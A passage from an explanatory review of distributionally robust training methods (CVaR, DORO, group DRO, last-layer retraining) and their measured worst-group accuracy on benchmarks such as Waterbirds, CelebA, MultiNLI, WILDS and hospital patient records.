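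Even a fair starting point can be unstable under ERM. Suppose a model has to predict one number for two equally large groups, whose true values are −1 and 1, and the loss is the absolute error. Predicting 0 gives both groups the same loss. But if one group becomes even slightly larger, ERM moves the prediction to that group's value. In a simulated classification task with two initially equal groups, random fluctuations were enough to trigger this instability, and on most runs the shrinking group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. Training for the worst case in a chi-squared ball kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

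Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Paid workers retyped tweets with help from models trained on various mixtures of the two, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user groups would change over time. Distributionally robust training raised the African-American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the other group. The workers' comments suggested that they particularly valued slang completions, so lower loss may not fully explain the improvement.

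The workers had been assigned tweets to copy, and nobody observed real users leaving, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than the size of the effect. Hashimoto and colleagues called the method unsuitable for high-stakes fairness decisions such as loans or admissions, because the cases with the highest losses may not match the demographic groups that need protection. They also left open whether a method could protect unknown groups without bad data distorting its results.

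### When the worst examples are errors

Suppose the two high losses in the ten-example data set come from wrong labels. ERM gives those two examples 20% of the total weight, CVaR at 40% gives them half, and CVaR at 20% gives them all of it. The model can then lower the CVaR loss at 20% only by fitting the wrong labels more closely. The same weights would be right if the two examples belonged to a neglected group, and the losses alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

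In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested whether this happens on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. They then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both robust methods became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods perform badly again but barely affected ERM. The flipping experiment is better evidence because removing high-loss examples may also remove people from groups that the model serves badly.

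Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), drops a small fraction ε of the examples in each training batch, those with the highest losses. It then computes CVaR or the chi-squared worst case on the rest and updates the model. For the ten losses, dropping the highest lowers CVaR at 20% from 1.0 to 0.6, and dropping the two highest lowers it to 0.1.

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, on CelebA (photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognise blond hair) and on CivilComments (online comments, where the task is to recognise toxic ones). Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

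| | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO had the higher score in every comparison, but several differences are within the margin of error, including the half-point gain for chi-squared on CelebA. Robust training also lowered average accuracy on CelebA, from 95.0% with ERM to 82.8% with CVaR.

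Training used no group labels, but the researchers used them on the validation set to choose the model and settings. None of the label-free selection rules they tried was satisfactory. On CelebA, CVaR with DORO did best at a level α of 25%, far from what the group bound suggests, since the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data.

DORO works only if outliers are much rarer than members of the smallest group. If the two bad examples are a real group and ε is 20%, DORO removes the group it should protect. Its guarantee on worst-group loss includes an error term of 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where σ² bounds the average squared loss. For CelebA's smallest group and the best-performing ε of 0.5%, this term is about 27σ, which is too large for the guarantee to be informative. The problem remains a research topic, and *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*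 (2026) starts from the same weakness in f-divergence methods.

### Why it can return the ERM classifier

A second difficulty arises even with clean data, when classifiers are measured by their error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that, with the 0-or-1 loss, worst-case error over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as average error, provided that the worst-case error is below 100%. Every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, so the worst distribution moves weight from the correct answers to the mistakes. The worst-case loss therefore depends only on how many mistakes there are, not on where they fall.

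For CVaR the relation is especially simple, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

Minimizing CVaR can select a classifier that does worse on a rare group. In one example, the rare group makes up 10% of the data. The first classifier makes errors on 4% of all cases, all of them in the rare group, so it misclassifies 40% of that group. The second makes errors on 5% of cases in every group. At a level of 10%, CVaR is 0.4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so minimizing it selects the first. A smaller level doesn't help, because many classifiers then have the same CVaR. On Waterbirds, protecting the smallest group requires a level of 1.2%, and every classifier with an error rate above 1.2% then has a CVaR of 1.

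Hu and colleagues have two further results for the smooth losses used in training. The first assumes a model that can represent any function, knowledge of the true training distribution, and a standard classification loss such as cross-entropy. Such a model can set its answer for each input separately, so improving its answer for one input never requires worsening its answer for another. Under these conditions, at least one DRO solution makes the same decisions as the classifier with the lowest possible error on the training distribution.

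The second result covers finite data and ordinary models with a single numerical output, including neural networks. Any point where DRO training can converge is also a point where ERM could converge with a steeper loss, one whose slope grows faster as the loss rises. For example, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss. Training with a steeper loss is still meant to achieve low error on the training distribution, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

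Even with this last result, the DRO classifier can differ from an ERM classifier trained with the original loss. A model too simple to fit every case may learn a different boundary under a steeper loss, and stopping training early can also change the result. The 12-point gain for CVaR on CelebA shows that the difference can be considerable in practice. The theory does rule out using the worst-case error rate to choose between classifiers, because it leads to the same choice as average error.

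Randomised predictions are one way around the result. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at most one of them wrong on any example. Picking one at random for each prediction keeps average accuracy at 90% but limits the expected error on any example to 20%, so CVaR at 10% falls from 1 to 0.2. The disadvantage is that the same case can get a different answer each time.

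Hu and colleagues proposed modifying f-divergence DRO so that only the proportions of user-defined categories can change. They tested this version with linear models on eight data sets, using the class labels as categories. Plain f-divergence DRO had a higher average error than ERM on all eight. On US census records, ERM and plain DRO both had a worst-case error of 30.4% over changes in class proportions. The category version reduced this to 19.1%, but average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

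### Sets between the two extremes

Restricting the shifts to group proportions brings back group DRO's blind spot, which is change within a group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, allow both kinds of shift. Their set contains every mixture of the groups and also lets each group's distribution move within its own Wasserstein ball:

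$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g} q_g Q_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1,\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

The subscript ∞ means that no individual example may move further than the radius. Distances are between the network's representations of the images just before its final layer, and labels cannot change. Because the radius shrinks with the square root of the group's size n_g, smaller groups get more protection. With the original Waterbirds training set, the ball around the 56 waterbirds on land would have a radius about eight times that of the ball around the 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm adds one step to group DRO. Before each update, it moves the example's representation in the direction that raises the loss, up to the radius.

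To test it, Jo and colleagues changed what the rare groups looked like between training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in the training images and wore glasses in the test images. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1% for the hierarchical method and 59.8% for group DRO. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, and the hierarchical method scored 93.7% to group DRO's 91.7%. On the original versions, the gains were only 1.1 points for CelebA and 0.2 for Waterbirds. Plain Wasserstein DRO, with one ball around the whole data set, did much worse than the hierarchical method on both shifted data sets at every radius they tried, since it does not separately account for changes in group proportions.

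The new tests favour the method because they contain the kind of shift it is designed for, but they do show that group DRO's protection can weaken sharply when a rare group changes. The method still needs group labels and a value for ε, which the researchers chose by holding out the most unusual training examples in each group. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* instead learns a separate radius for each group from validation data. This replaces manual tuning, but the learned radii are useful only if the validation data resemble the future cases.

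In 2025 Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, enlarged the set in a different way. Their network has shared internal features but a separate final classifier, or expert, for each of the m groups. Let R_ij be the loss of expert i on data from group j. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{ii} \;+\; \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{ij}$$

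The first term keeps each expert good at its own group. The second penalises the worst of all m² pairings, so four groups give sixteen possible worst cases. When the model is in use, nobody knows a new case's group, so the system averages the experts' outputs or uses a small extra network to weight them. The method guards against applying the wrong expert to a case, but because the pairings involve only the training groups, it does not add new kinds of cases to the set as a Wasserstein ball does.

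Across eight data sets, Multi-Expert DRO had an average worst-group accuracy of 69.5%, compared with 67.4% for group DRO. Giving group DRO several final classifiers without Multi-Expert DRO's objective raised its score to only 67.8%, so most of the gain came from the objective, but simply reweighting the groups reached 68.7%. The gains were larger for data from new sources. On tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data, Multi-Expert DRO's accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 68.4% for group DRO, although ERM reached 84.2% when pretrained on ImageNet.

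Implementation affects accuracy at least as much as some of these improvements do. On the standard Waterbirds test, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% in the comparison by Jo and colleagues and 84.1% in the controlled experiment by Jeong and colleagues. This 6.5-point difference is larger than either team's reported gain over group DRO on Waterbirds.

### Choosing how wide to make the set

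A wide set of distributions covers shifts that nobody anticipated, but it also covers many that will never happen. Training against those lowers the model's accuracy or puts extra weight on mislabelled examples, because they have the highest losses. A narrow set avoids much of this problem only if someone knows which shifts to expect. Group DRO needs the right groups, the hierarchical method also needs a plausible estimate of how much the data within each group can change, and DORO needs an estimate of how many examples are bad.

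Training data from a single period or place are not enough to make the choice, since they don't show how later cases will differ. Validation data can help if they include enough examples of each relevant group. The DORO experiments on CelebA did not use group labels in training, but still needed them to find that a level of 25% worked better than one near the smallest group's actual share of 0.8%.

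## Benchmark experiments with known groups

In most tests of group DRO, every training example has the group label the method needs, and the groups isolate a shortcut that the researchers already know about. Sagawa and colleagues set this pattern with Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, three tasks that researchers still use.

### The tasks and models

CelebA, the blond-hair task from the DORO experiments, has 162,770 training photographs. Gender is the spurious attribute because few of the blond people are men. Hair colour and gender together define four groups, the smallest of which is blond men, with 1,387 photographs.

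In MultiNLI, a language task, the model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the second sentences, and they often produced a contradiction by adding a negation. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" therefore predict the label "contradiction". This pattern fails on a pair such as "The shop closes on Sundays" and "The shop is never open on Sundays", where the first sentence implies the second. The three labels, each with and without a negation word, give six groups. The smallest, implication with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

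For the two image tasks, Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. For MultiNLI, they used BERT, a language model pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. They trained each model further on the task, once with ERM and once with group DRO.

### Three levels of regularization

The first comparison used standard settings and long training, up to 300 passes over the data for Waterbirds. The second added a strong ℓ2 penalty, which charges the model for large parameters by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The third stopped training early, after one pass over the images or three over the sentence pairs. Test accuracy was as follows:

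| Setting | Task | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
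| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Under standard settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so group DRO had almost no training loss to redistribute. It did no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as no improvement, though group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

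With a strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every example. ERM fit the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on the *training* images fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA, while group DRO kept 97.5% and 93.4%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties gave results similar to or worse than those with no penalty, and only early stopping helped.

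The gaps of 50 to 80 points in the regularized image experiments exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the settings that help group DRO also hurt ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 60.0% without added regularization and 6.7% with early stopping, a setting that a practitioner using ERM would not choose.

The penalty's effect on group DRO itself has been replicated. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reports a rerun in which a stronger penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 42.0% to 85.4% on CelebA and from 76.5% to 84.2% on Waterbirds, all within about two points of the original figures.

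### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalize worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's training loss that grows as the group gets smaller:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

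Here L̂_g is the average training loss in group g, n_g is the number of training examples in it, and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The added term roughly estimates how much higher the group's loss will be on new cases.

The best value of C for Waterbirds was 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. If their training losses were 0.10 and 0.30, the adjusted losses would be 0.37 and 0.33. The algorithm would then treat the waterbirds on land as the worst group and keep reducing their loss, despite their much lower training loss. The same adjustment would have no effect in ERM, since adding a constant to an average doesn't change which model minimizes it.

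On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting C to 4 on Waterbirds overcompensated and worsened performance on the large groups.

### The tuned comparison and its cost

In the study's fairest test, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. They searched over penalty strengths and stopping times, as well as values of C for group DRO, and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also included upweighting, which gives every group equal weight.

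| Task | ERM, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Upweighting, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Group DRO beat tuned ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks. Group DRO's lead over upweighting is about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, and those errors reflect only the size of the test groups, not the variation between training runs. MultiNLI gives clearer evidence for group DRO's adaptive weights, because group DRO beat upweighting by 13 points. Upweighting did slightly worse than ERM on this task, apparently because it overemphasized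 the rare groups.

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues call this reduction small, but on Waterbirds it more than doubles the error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%. In 10,000 images with the training proportions, total errors would rise from about 300 to 650. About 117 of the images would show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. If this is also ERM's worst group, group DRO would reduce its errors from about 42 to at most 10. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error in the smallest group is than an error elsewhere.

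### Retraining only the last layer

In a classification network, most layers convert the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer weights those features to produce an answer. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may not have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned this but put too much weight on the background in its last layer.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For another ERM network, whose training images showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds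 reached 95.5%, so the first two had learned to recognize the birds almost as well as a network that had no background cues to learn from.

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), makes use of those features:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data with group labels, and cut every group down to the size of the smallest.
4. Fit a new linear layer to the features of these balanced examples.

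Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. DFR's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. DFR needs no group labels on the training set, and its only setting to tune is the strength of the last layer's regularization.

The comparison favours DFR in one respect, because DFR fits the last layer to the validation data, whereas group DRO uses those data only to choose settings. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, measured the effect by fitting the last layer to the same features with balanced data from either the training or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation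 data. On CelebA, where the smallest training group is much larger, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out where group DRO's improvement comes from. If group DRO learned better features, a network trained with it should still outperform an ERM network after both have their last layers retrained. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the ERM network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across the paper's image and text tasks, no group-robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining, so group DRO's improvement came mostly from a better last layer.

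Izmailov and colleagues found that late in training, group DRO networks often did badly on the worst group, but retraining the last layer restored much of their accuracy. The networks still had the useful features, but their last layer had come to rely more on the shortcut. Strong regularization penalties likewise improved the last layer without consistently improving the features. These results help explain why group DRO needs regularization.

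Last-layer retraining works because the held-out data are balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training data and the held-out data. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Their measurements didn't support their initial hypothesis that retraining helped because the network had not already fitted the held-out examples.

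The evidence is weaker for text. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that on MultiNLI, retraining only BERT's last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had found a gain of almost nine points. With RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, retraining made almost no difference. The worst group in the *UNMASK* test has only 87 sentence pairs, so each pair changes accuracy by more than a point, but the small sample can't explain a drop of 24 points. A good last layer is probably not always enough when the task depends on how words combine.

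### Scores in 2026

Group DRO still appears in most comparisons of this kind. Recent ones include Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, and Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, as well as *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) and *Rank2Replace* (2026). The table gives worst-group accuracy for group DRO and for one strong competitor from each comparison:

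| Comparison | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | Competitor | Competitor, Waterbirds | Competitor, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 91.4% | 88.9% | Their own method | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 89.3% | Their own method | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | 89.9% | 88.9% | DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* | 86.5% | 88.3% | CPT, from 2024 | 93.5% | 92.0% |
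| *Rank2Replace* | 54.0% | 56.3% | DFR | 46.3% | 84.1% |

Group DRO is no longer the best method on either task, though in the first three comparisons it stays within about three points of the competing method. These figures are not independent, because Wang and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier publications, including the group DRO scores for Waterbirds and CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues obtained in 2019. The *Rank2Replace* results come from a different setup, in which ERM reached only 37.1% on Waterbirds. In that setup, DFR was far ahead of group DRO on CelebA but behind it on Waterbirds, so even the ranking of methods can depend on the setup.

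The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the choice among these methods. In 2022 Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ERM and DFR by starting from ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. That version's categories include many of the Waterbirds species. Even an ordinary ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% once it had a new last layer. A high Waterbirds score is therefore weak evidence that a method learns better features, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the task as a main measure of feature learning.

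### Limits of a single known shortcut

These benchmarks are good at measuring the effect of one shortcut because the researchers know which attribute is misleading and can measure accuracy on examples where it suggests the wrong label. On Waterbirds they also control the backgrounds, so the experiments with grey backgrounds can separate how well the network recognizes birds from how much it relies on the background.

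Group DRO and DFR need some examples in which bird and background disagree. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water in training. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, and DFR's from 90.7% to 15.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues had shown that a network can learn the birds' features well from such data, but neither method can correct the weights without the missing examples.

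Correcting several shortcuts at once is harder because each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem on CelebA. They withheld gender and instead supplied lipstick, which is related to gender, and four attributes meant as distractions (glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Combined with hair colour, these five attributes made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when gender was supplied and 37.8% for ERM. The result is encouraging, but there was only one shortcut to correct, and lipstick was a good proxy for it. Ten yes-or-no attributes and a two-way label would make 2,048 groups, with an average of only 79 CelebA photographs each.

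Group DRO also does worse when training labels are wrong. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels at random, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 66.9% on CelebA. With 30% flipped, it was 52.2% on Waterbirds and 54.8% on CelebA. Small groups are especially vulnerable if the group labels are derived from the same wrong labels. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels would add about 350 mislabeled landbirds to the group of waterbirds on land, which would have only about 50 real members, so group DRO would put extra weight on a group made up mostly of errors.

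A shortcut that nobody has identified affects neither the training objective nor the reported score. A Waterbirds model could reach 91% accuracy in all four groups and still misclassify most birds photographed in flight, because worst-group accuracy covers only the groups the researchers chose to measure.

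## Large comparisons across datasets and patient records

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI each contain a misleading pattern that researchers knew about in advance. In other datasets, a model can do badly on a group because the group is rare, its cases are noisier, or the training data contain no examples of it. Several teams have therefore compared many methods on many datasets under common rules. Worst-group training does much worse in these comparisons than on the three original tasks.

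### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They treat each input as a set of core features, which determine the label, plus attributes such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

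The factor that contains only core features should be the same in training and in use. Skewed attributes distort the middle factor, and skewed labels distort P(y). This gives four basic kinds of shift, which often occur together:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a label in training but not in testing, as in Waterbirds.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
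- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: the test data include attribute values that never occur in training.

In the main experiment, the algorithms had no attribute labels for either the training or the validation data. Group DRO then works over classes instead of the true groups. On Waterbirds, for example, it can give more weight to waterbirds as a whole but not to waterbirds on land. The researchers still used the true groups to score the test set. Worst-group accuracy on six of the datasets, and the mean over all 12, was as follows:

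| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Group DRO | Class resampling | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 50.2% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 60.2% | 68.3% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 48.2% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 68.0% | 67.4% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
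| NICO++ (photographs) | 35.0% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 30.6% | 38.0% |
| Mean of all 12 | 59.9% | 57.8% | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.2% |

Group DRO is less reliable than the means suggest. It beat ERM on seven of the 12 datasets, and 33 of the 55 points it gained in total came from CheXpert. Without CheXpert, its average advantage falls from 4.6 points to 2.0. Sampling equally from each class did about as well, both on CheXpert and on average, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting for rare labels rather than from group DRO's adaptive weights.

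CheXpert and MultiNLI show when it is enough to run group DRO over classes instead of the true groups. CheXpert has a strong class imbalance, and giving more weight to the worse class also helps the worst group. MultiNLI's classes are balanced, and its difficult cases are sentence pairs in which a negation word points to the wrong label. Weighting the classes can't single out those pairs, and group DRO over classes had a worst-group accuracy of 64.1%, below ERM's 66.4%. When Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the true groups on the same task, it reached 77.7%.

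Across all the algorithms, Yang and colleagues found consistent gains only under spurious correlation and class imbalance. To find out why, they balanced the data separately for the network's feature layers and its final classifier. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and by 11.9 under class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance, where balancing the feature layers' data raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Under attribute generalization, both kinds of balancing lowered accuracy slightly. A new classifier can only correct the weight that a model puts on features it has already learned.

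These averages are weaker evidence about spurious correlation than they appear, because Waterbirds and CelebA also have unequal classes. Of the 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues mark only MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, as having a spurious correlation and no other shift. Group DRO with classes as the groups gained one point on MetaShift.

### Selecting a model and measuring its errors

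Training produces a candidate model for each setting and stopping point. Yang and colleagues tested rules for choosing among these candidates without group labels. On six datasets, they compared each rule with an oracle that always picks the candidate with the best worst-group test accuracy. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 1.8 points below the oracle's. Choosing by overall accuracy left an average gap of 15.0 points, and a gap of 30.9 points on CheXpert. A team without group labels can therefore avoid most of the loss by changing its selection rule, at least where the groups with low accuracy tend to belong to classes with low accuracy.

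High worst-group accuracy can come with low precision, which is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. On representative datasets, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. To see why, suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. One model detects 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Its accuracy is 60% on the sick patients and 98% on the healthy ones, and 60% of its alarms are correct. A second model detects 45 and raises 95 false alarms. Its accuracy is 90% on both groups, but only 32% of its alarms are correct. Worst-group accuracy is 30 points higher for the second model, but a hospital that treats every patient the model flags might well prefer the first.

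### New hospitals, cameras and sources

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested group DRO, with attribute labels available, on ten datasets whose shifts arose in real use. In most of them, the test data come at least partly from sources absent from training, such as a different hospital's tissue slides or photographs from new wildlife cameras. The exception is CivilComments, where the training and test sets contain the same demographic groups and the score is accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

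On CivilComments, ERM had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%, which group DRO raised to 70.0%. Group DRO scored below ERM on the other nine datasets. Some of the differences were negligible, such as 53.3% against 53.8% on product reviews, but on the wildlife photographs group DRO scored 23.9 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 31.0 for ERM. The wildlife result fits the theory, since group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training groups, and photographs from a new camera are not such a mixture. Two methods designed for other kinds of shift reached a worst-group accuracy of about 66% on CivilComments. Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to an implementation that drew extra examples from the minority groups, so resampling may also account for much of group DRO's 14-point gain.

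A more recent comparison, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), trained models on text from two sources. In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and these proportions were reversed for testing. A model that only recognised the source would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in testing. Averaged over two sets of clinical notes and one of hate speech, worst-group accuracy after the reversal was 57% for both ERM and group DRO. Discarding examples until source and label were unrelated raised it to 65%, and duplicating examples for the same purpose raised it to 64%. On the clinical notes used to predict death, ERM scored 37%, group DRO 36% and both resampling methods 47%.

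Tan, Sheng and colleagues also found that accuracy after the shift had a nearly linear relationship with the size of the shift on each dataset, but that worst-group accuracy on data like the training set did not predict it. They recommend testing a model on a series of artificially shifted samples before deploying it.

### Three hospital databases

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed test on patient records. It used three databases. One covered 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. The other two held intensive-care records, with 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III, which covers a Boston hospital, and 30,680 from eICU, which covers units across the United States. For the Stanford patients, the models predicted on admission who would die in hospital, who would stay at least seven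 days, and who would return within 30 days of discharge. For each intensive-care database, they predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The researchers grouped patients separately by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

The baseline was ERM on the pooled data of all patients. Against it, the researchers tested a separate model for each group, batches with equal numbers from each group, and selection by worst-group performance. They also tested five versions of group DRO, which differ in how they decide which group is doing worst:

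- the group's average loss, as Sagawa and colleagues used it;
- the loss plus a term that grows with the size of the group;
- the loss plus a term that shrinks as the group gets larger;
- the loss minus an estimate of the part due to how common the outcome is in the group;
- the AUC within the group, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't.

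With few exceptions, no alternative beat pooled ERM overall, in the worst group or in any individual group. On both intensive-care databases, pooled ERM performed best in all three comparisons, and for readmission no alternative improved anything. In the Stanford mortality task, DRO's only improvement was a slightly lower calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual risk) for patients aged 75 to 89. When the groups were age bands, DRO also made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. Selecting models by worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not raise the worst-group AUC.

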